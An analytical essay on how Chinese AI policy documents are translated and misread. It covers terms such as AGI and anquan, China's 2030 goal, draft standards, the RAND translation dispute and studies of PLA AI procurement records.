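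That may be a sensible default, but "AGI" is the better translation for Zhu. In the interview he said that general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and make decisions based on its own values. He also described a test for it modelled on the development of human infants. In a later television interview that Geopolitechs transcribed, he called his virtual child Tongtong "the first AGI agent". For the Politburo sentence, "general AI" with the Chinese in brackets would keep the ambiguity visible.

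### Whether China is racing to AGI

Even if every official use of the term meant AGI, that would not show that China was racing to build it. Chan therefore looked at behaviour as well, and proposed three indicators:

- A government sprinting towards AGI would import as many advanced chips as it could. Beijing has instead balanced imports of Nvidia's H200 against support for Chinese chipmakers.
- It would concentrate computing power. China is slowly linking scattered data centres into a national network, and Chan saw no sign that the state was taking over those of Alibaba or Tencent.
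- It would keep its best models secret. Beijing has promoted open models, and leading Chinese companies have continued to release them.

The chip indicator is the least convincing, because a government that expected a long contest over AGI might also accept slower progress now to avoid depending on an American supplier. The computing evidence is better. In ChinaTalk's debate, the character who believes in a race blames American export controls for the absence of giant clusters. The sceptic answers that China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, but spread them across small and often underused sites. When the industry ministry funded "AGI" projects, which it grouped with the metaverse, it asked for data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors. ChinaTalk found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon.

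Chan's third indicator may be changing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that Chinese laboratory leaders at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai reported no government pressure to close their models, despite press reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced ones. Restrictions that stopped companies from releasing their best models openly would count against Chan, though a government might also want them for commercial or security reasons unrelated to AGI.

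The best reply to Chan's view is that a country can spread AI through its economy and pursue AGI at the same time. A CSET op-ed made this case against Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan, who had praised China's focus on applications. It argued that China backs several routes to AGI, including brain-inspired systems and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. On the embodied route, putting robots into factories is itself a form of AGI research, so a policy focused on applications is weak evidence that China is indifferent to AGI.

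This reply answers the claim that Beijing doesn't care about AGI, but Chan's main conclusion is only that there is no all-out, state-driven rush. The evidence best fits a Chinese state that is funding AGI research for the long term without such a rush. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) likewise called the story of a two-country race misleading. Jamestown saw a "tacit endorsement of AGI" in Xi's April 2025 remarks, but there is little evidence for that reading. Xi calls for AI "Strongly Oriented Toward Applications" in the headline of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

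### Anquan: safety or security

Anquan (安全), which appears throughout Chinese AI policy, covers both "safety" and "security". In English-language debates, "AI safety" often refers to accidents and loss of human control, while "security" suggests hackers or threats to the state. Translators switch between the two words even within one text. DigiChina's translation of the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) has "safe, reliable, and controllable" development in one place and "secure and controllable" applications in another.

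The word became more important in July 2024, when the Third Plenum, a major meeting of the Party's Central Committee, called for a 人工智能安全监管制度. The Party's official English was "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translated it more directly as "an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Neither translation makes clear which dangers the Party meant, so Sheehan considered the clause's position in the plenum's decision. It appears in a subsection on public security governance, after food and drug safety and biosafety, and immediately after a call to strengthen cybersecurity. A separate section deals with online content. He concluded that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public.

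The commentaries that followed were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. A People's Daily article came closer to Western concerns, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and the controllability of large models. Where the context doesn't settle the meaning, Sheehan writes "safety/security", which is awkward but preserves the ambiguity.

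In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed 人工智能安全承诺 ("AI Safety Commitments"). Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw a "strong similarity" to the pledge that leading Western developers had made in Seoul that May. Both sets of companies promised to probe their models for severe threats, a process called red-teaming, and to be open about what the models can do. Singer also noted that the Chinese pledge has more on data security and open-source models but lacks the Seoul pledge's focus on setting red lines and deciding what to do if a model crosses them.

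Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, warned that Western readers were seeing agreement where there was none. He compared the pledge with standards for generative AI that China released the following year, to which ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed. The standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. When Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two gave only statements about the government's good work. A company that promises "red-teaming" for anquan may therefore mean, at least partly, testing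 for political obedience.

Colville's evidence shows what the companies must do to operate legally in China, but not that political control is all they meant by the pledge. Other documents refer plainly to loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, examined version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025. The framework recommends that humans keep final decision-making authority, suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations, and warns that AI could help terrorists acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer judged that it was aimed mainly at Chinese regulators and companies, which makes it harder to dismiss as diplomacy. In an earlier China Media Project article, Colville had noted a warning in the framework's first version that AI might one day compete with humans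 for control.

The framework is advisory, however, and Sheehan and Singer agree that China's binding AI rules have focused mainly on political content. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was therefore only partly right to write that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Chinese experts and standards bodies share many of those concerns, but the state has done far more to act on its concerns about speech.

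### The 2030 goal

A smaller dispute concerns the best-known line of the 2017 AI plan, which says China will become the 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030. DigiChina translates the phrase as "the world's primary AI innovation center", while The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) has "the world's premier AI innovation center". A looser version in circulation is "a global innovation centre".

The translation depends on 主要, which means "main" or "major". "Premier" is too strong because it implies that China would be the best, and "a global innovation centre" is too weak because it omits the word. Chinese has no articles, so both "the world's primary centre" and "a major world centre" are possible, but only the second suggests that China expects to have equals.

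This matters less because the same sentence also calls for AI theory, technology and applications to reach "world-leading" levels, which is a large ambition in any version. The Chinese text qualifies "world-leading" with 总体 ("overall"), which DigiChina omitted. Headlines and summaries have strayed further from the Chinese than the translations have. Associated Press' *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* (2017) described the goal as "leadership", and the 2022 report by Hannas and Chang described it as becoming "the world's leading AI power". The State Council wrote about an innovation centre and the level of Chinese technology, and a country can reach a world-leading level without being ahead of everyone else.

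## How much one document can prove

Sceptics of document-based analysis argue that even an accurate translation of a Chinese document will mislead anyone who mistakes the document's rank, stage of drafting or purpose. Messingschlager's *Lost in translation* distinguishes competence (language plus data) from expertise (context plus judgement). When Xi Jinping promoted "common prosperity" (共同富裕) in 2021, Western headlines described a Maoist turn. The headlines got the slogan right but left out officials' explanation that the policy meant neither egalitarianism nor robbing the rich. That explanation is weak evidence too, since a government worried about investors would probably offer it whether or not it was true.

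### An expert draft mistaken for a bill

In August 2023 Zhou Hui's group published the first of the two expert drafts of an AI law. It looks like a statute, with numbered articles and penalties, and it would have required permits for AI activities on a "negative list". A reader who mistook it for a government bill could have reported that China was about to require permits for its riskiest AI. But the draft's Chinese title identifies it as a suggestion from experts, and DigiChina called it an "expert proposal" in the title of its forum on the draft.

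The second group published its competing draft in 2024, which is another sign that neither text was the government's. The drafts are good evidence of what well-placed Chinese lawyers were willing to propose, but the permit system is still a proposal three years later.

### Four versions of the same requirements

China's basic requirements for generative AI services went through four versions in 18 months. They add detail to the 2023 interim measures, which ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes as relatively abstract. The detail matters to companies because they must document how they comply with those measures when they register a service.

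- October 2023: TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) was a draft technical document from the cybersecurity standards committee. It listed 31 safety risks and called for more foreign-language material in training data.
- February 2024: TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) was the finished technical document. It added a security assessment of the supply chain for the hardware and software underlying a model.
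- May 2024: State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) was a draft national standard that drew on the technical document and was again open for comment.
- April 2025: CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* is an English version of the final national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The final text has much more detail than the draft on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission.

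An analyst could have quoted the October draft accurately and still missed the supply chain assessment, which is important to anyone studying China's dependence on foreign chips. One who quoted the May 2024 draft accurately but read no later version would have underestimated the attention to privacy and copyright.

CSET tries to prevent such mistakes. Its page for the October draft has a translator's note that TC260 has since issued a definitive version, with a link to the English translation. But the note doesn't help someone who finds the draft quoted in another report. CSET's translation of the final national standard is dated 28 May 2026, almost 11 months after the Chinese text went online. In the meantime, CSET's latest English version was a superseded draft.

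The final version can mislead too. Its GB/T prefix marks it as a recommended standard, and CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The standard shows what regulators want from companies, but an analyst needs other evidence to say what the companies do.

### The 2017 AI plan as a bid for dominance

Many foreign readers took the 2017 AI plan as proof that China was trying to dominate the world through AI. The plan gives some support to this reading. It seeks a "first-mover advantage" in AI, sets the 2030 goal, and calls for civilian and military institutions to share advances.

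The plan's translators warned against that conclusion on the day they published the English text. Rogier Creemers wrote in the accompanying essay, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), that it would be wrong to see the plan merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination". He placed it in a tradition of central planning aimed at domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country and traffic in its largest cities. Military modernisation was one goal among several. He also thought that some phrases were there only to placate officials in the bureaucracy.

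In their part of the essay, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster considered who stood to gain from the plan. They concluded that the science ministry and its allies, who were losing influence, had driven the plan and linked AI to almost every other notable science programme. If they are right, some of the plan's grand language was probably meant to argue for the ministry's own importance.

The translators did not all read the plan the same way. Elsa Kania, who wrote the third part, thought China's leaders saw technological innovation as a core part of international competition, and that China might surpass the United States in AI. She stressed the plan's detailed agenda, its funding and its military uses. Creemers had allowed for some of this with the word "merely", and he expected China to spend considerable resources on the plan. The essay therefore counts against treating dominance as the plan's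 single purpose, but it doesn't show that the plan was harmless or only domestic.

Like Ding, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) complained about a different mistake in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, the numerous "unfounded reports" that China already led the world in AI or had surpassed the United States. They cited a government-connected Chinese institute that had found China still behind on most indicators. They also asked whether the plan might fade, as earlier national pushes on big data and the internet of things appeared to have done.

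The 2017 reports were wrong because they described a lead that China did not have at the time, even though its AI industry has since become one of the strongest in the world. Within months of the plan's release, the science ministry was running an implementation office with 15 other agencies, and three military organisations had seats in that office.

Even specialists can overstate a plan when they summarise it in one line. A table in Triolo and Goodrich's essay describes the 2017 document as a "roadmap for China to dominate AI sector globally by 2030". Like the headlines about "leadership", that goes beyond what the State Council wrote. Someone who copied that line would be citing two experts for a claim that the rest of their essay does not support.

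### The RAND dispute

The best-known recent quarrel over the reading of Chinese documents concerns China's strategy at large, and AI has little part in it. In October 2025 the American research organisation RAND published a report by Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain (2025), in *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry*, which asked whether the two countries could make their rivalry less dangerous. If China had fixed and uncompromising plans for global primacy, there would be little point in trying. The report therefore checked the Chinese sources behind four writers whose work had encouraged that view:

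- Rush Doshi, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden
- Nadège Rolland, a former adviser to the French defence ministry
- Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister
- Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration

All four know Chinese well, but Mazarr and colleagues accused them of sometimes relying on a narrow set of sources and taking those sources out of context. They also accused several of the four of choosing English that was more hawkish than the Chinese.

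Mazarr and colleagues take one example from a speech that Hu Jintao, then China's leader, gave to Chinese ambassadors in 2009. Doshi translated 先手棋 (*xianshouqi*) as "offensive moves" and used it as evidence that China had turned to a more assertive strategy. The phrase comes from board games, where it refers to having the first move. Mazarr and colleagues preferred "taking the initiative" or "preemptive moves". "Taking the initiative" is clearly better, but "preemptive" will remind many English readers of a military strike, so it hardly softens the phrase.

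The rest of the paragraph in Hu's speech is more useful than either translation. Hu told the ambassadors to make such moves on issues involving China's core interests and to guide events in a direction favourable to China, but also to act within China's capabilities and promote world peace and development. These instructions fit a more active foreign policy, which Mazarr and colleagues don't dispute, but they are weak evidence about whether China planned to displace the United States.

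Another example works against the report. In a 2012 speech about the Soviet collapse, Xi said that those who tried to save the Soviet Union had lacked 专政工具 (*zhuanzheng gongju*). Pottinger and two co-authors translated this as "tools of dictatorship". Mazarr and colleagues proposed "tools of executive power and control", arguing that the phrase does not contain the Chinese word for dictatorship, 独裁.

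But 专政 is also a word for dictatorship. It appears in China's constitution in the phrase usually translated as "people's democratic dictatorship", as Mazarr and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In Marxist writing it refers to the rule of one class over others, and it lacks the stigma of 独裁, which Chinese speakers rarely apply to themselves. "Tools of dictatorship" with a note on the Marxist meaning would be better than a phrase that removes the ideology. The report is more convincing when it argues that Xi was expressing a fear of losing control at home. The quotation also came from a leak, so both sides were arguing over the exact wording of a speech with no official text.

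The South China Morning Post covered the charges in an article that Pearls and Irritations republished as *‘Hawkish’ interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*. The article includes no response from any of the four writers. It adds the example of Pottinger and the former congressman Mike Gallagher, who had quoted Xi telling Vladimir Putin in 2023, about changes unseen for a century, that "we are the ones driving these changes together". The article offers "Let's work together to promote" as a closer translation, and notes that the short video clip does not make clear what Xi was referring to. A clip this short can't establish what Xi thinks about world order, whichever translation is right.

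RAND later withdrew *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025), whose page now says that the document "has been withdrawn for further review" but gives no reason. In a general notice, *Publication Withdrawn*, RAND says that withdrawals are exceedingly rare and may be needed to uphold its standards or for other reasons. The withdrawal therefore doesn't show which of the report's translations were wrong, and readers have to check each one against the Chinese.

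The two sides are closer than the charges suggest. Mazarr and colleagues wrote that China does threaten American interests and that their argument was "ultimately one of degree". They also acknowledged that neither Doshi nor Rudd held the most extreme view of China's aims, and quoted Doshi's support for reassuring Beijing on specific issues.

### Reading many documents together

Ignoring documents is also risky. Messingschlager points out that Western governments were late to notice China's push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, although signs of it had long appeared in Chinese sources. The best reply to the sceptics is to read many documents together, preferably ones that weren't written to impress an audience. CSET has done this with procurement notices from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. A notice that a unit has bought a particular drone is better evidence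 of what the military is doing than a general's speech about the future of war.

The first large study was CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, published in October 2021. Its researchers collected 66,207 procurement records from April to November 2020, of which 18,354 were public contract awards for equipment ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. They searched these awards for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", and found 523 possible AI contracts. They then removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as contracts for military education that matched the keyword "learning", leaving 343. About a third of these were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles.

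These 343 contracts made up 1.9 percent of the public awards. That share gives readers a sense of scale they can't get from speeches about "intelligentized" warfare. CSET also released the raw contract data, so other researchers can check the selection.

The study's estimate of total spending is much less certain. CSET estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, or roughly 1.9 percent of its equipment budget. But only 205 of the AI contracts listed a price, and at an average of $240,000 they total about $49 million. Most of the estimate therefore depends on the assumption that public contracts reflect the military's overall priorities. CSET thought the most expensive AI projects were probably classified.

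*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined who wins these contracts. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, and checked a sample of the model's work by hand. The notices named 1,560 winners, of which 338 had won at least two contracts.

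State-owned companies and research institutions with defence ties took 11 of the top 15 places. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. The 2021 study also found that most suppliers were young private companies, and agreement between two sets of records makes the result more convincing.

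A high share of newcomers among contract winners may still partly reflect which notices the military publishes. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) explain in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA advertises publicly to attract companies that have not worked with it before. Established defence companies can also win contracts by invitation, without a public notice. A collection of public notices would therefore overrepresent newcomers, however carefully the researchers counted.

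McFaul and colleagues do not claim that the notices they studied represent all of the PLA's AI purchases, and they expect that many nontraditional vendors have hidden or informal ties to the state. Some of their data for early 2023 is missing, so they compared only May to December of each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, or about 20 percent, though they report 16 percent. The increase could mean that the PLA bought more AI or that it published a larger share of its purchases.

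The type of notice also affects how much it can prove. An award shows that the military chose a supplier, while a request for proposals shows only that it wanted something. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024, including one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. That request is good evidence of ambition, but it doesn't show that anyone has built the system.

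### A shrinking public record

Readers can't check that request themselves. The notices behind the 2026 study are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out citations to individual documents for that reason and because the documents are sensitive. They invite readers to contact them with questions. The omission may be unavoidable, but it means readers have to rely on the study's account of what the documents say.

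Other sources have also become harder to access. In April 2023 CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic writing, suspended foreign access to some of its collections, including dissertations and conference papers. News reports that spring described similar limits on foreign customers of Wind, a Chinese provider of financial and company data. Finished standards can also take months to appear, as CSET complained.

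The documents that remain public are probably not a random sample. Even in the 2020 procurement records, about a quarter of the entries were marked confidential or secret. Sensitive material is the most likely to disappear, so the absence of a military project from the public record is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The absence of a rule for companies is stronger evidence, because companies need to know the rules they must follow. If China had a binding licensing system for AI models, thousands of developers would have to know about it, and foreign analysts would probably hear of it even if they couldn't get the text.
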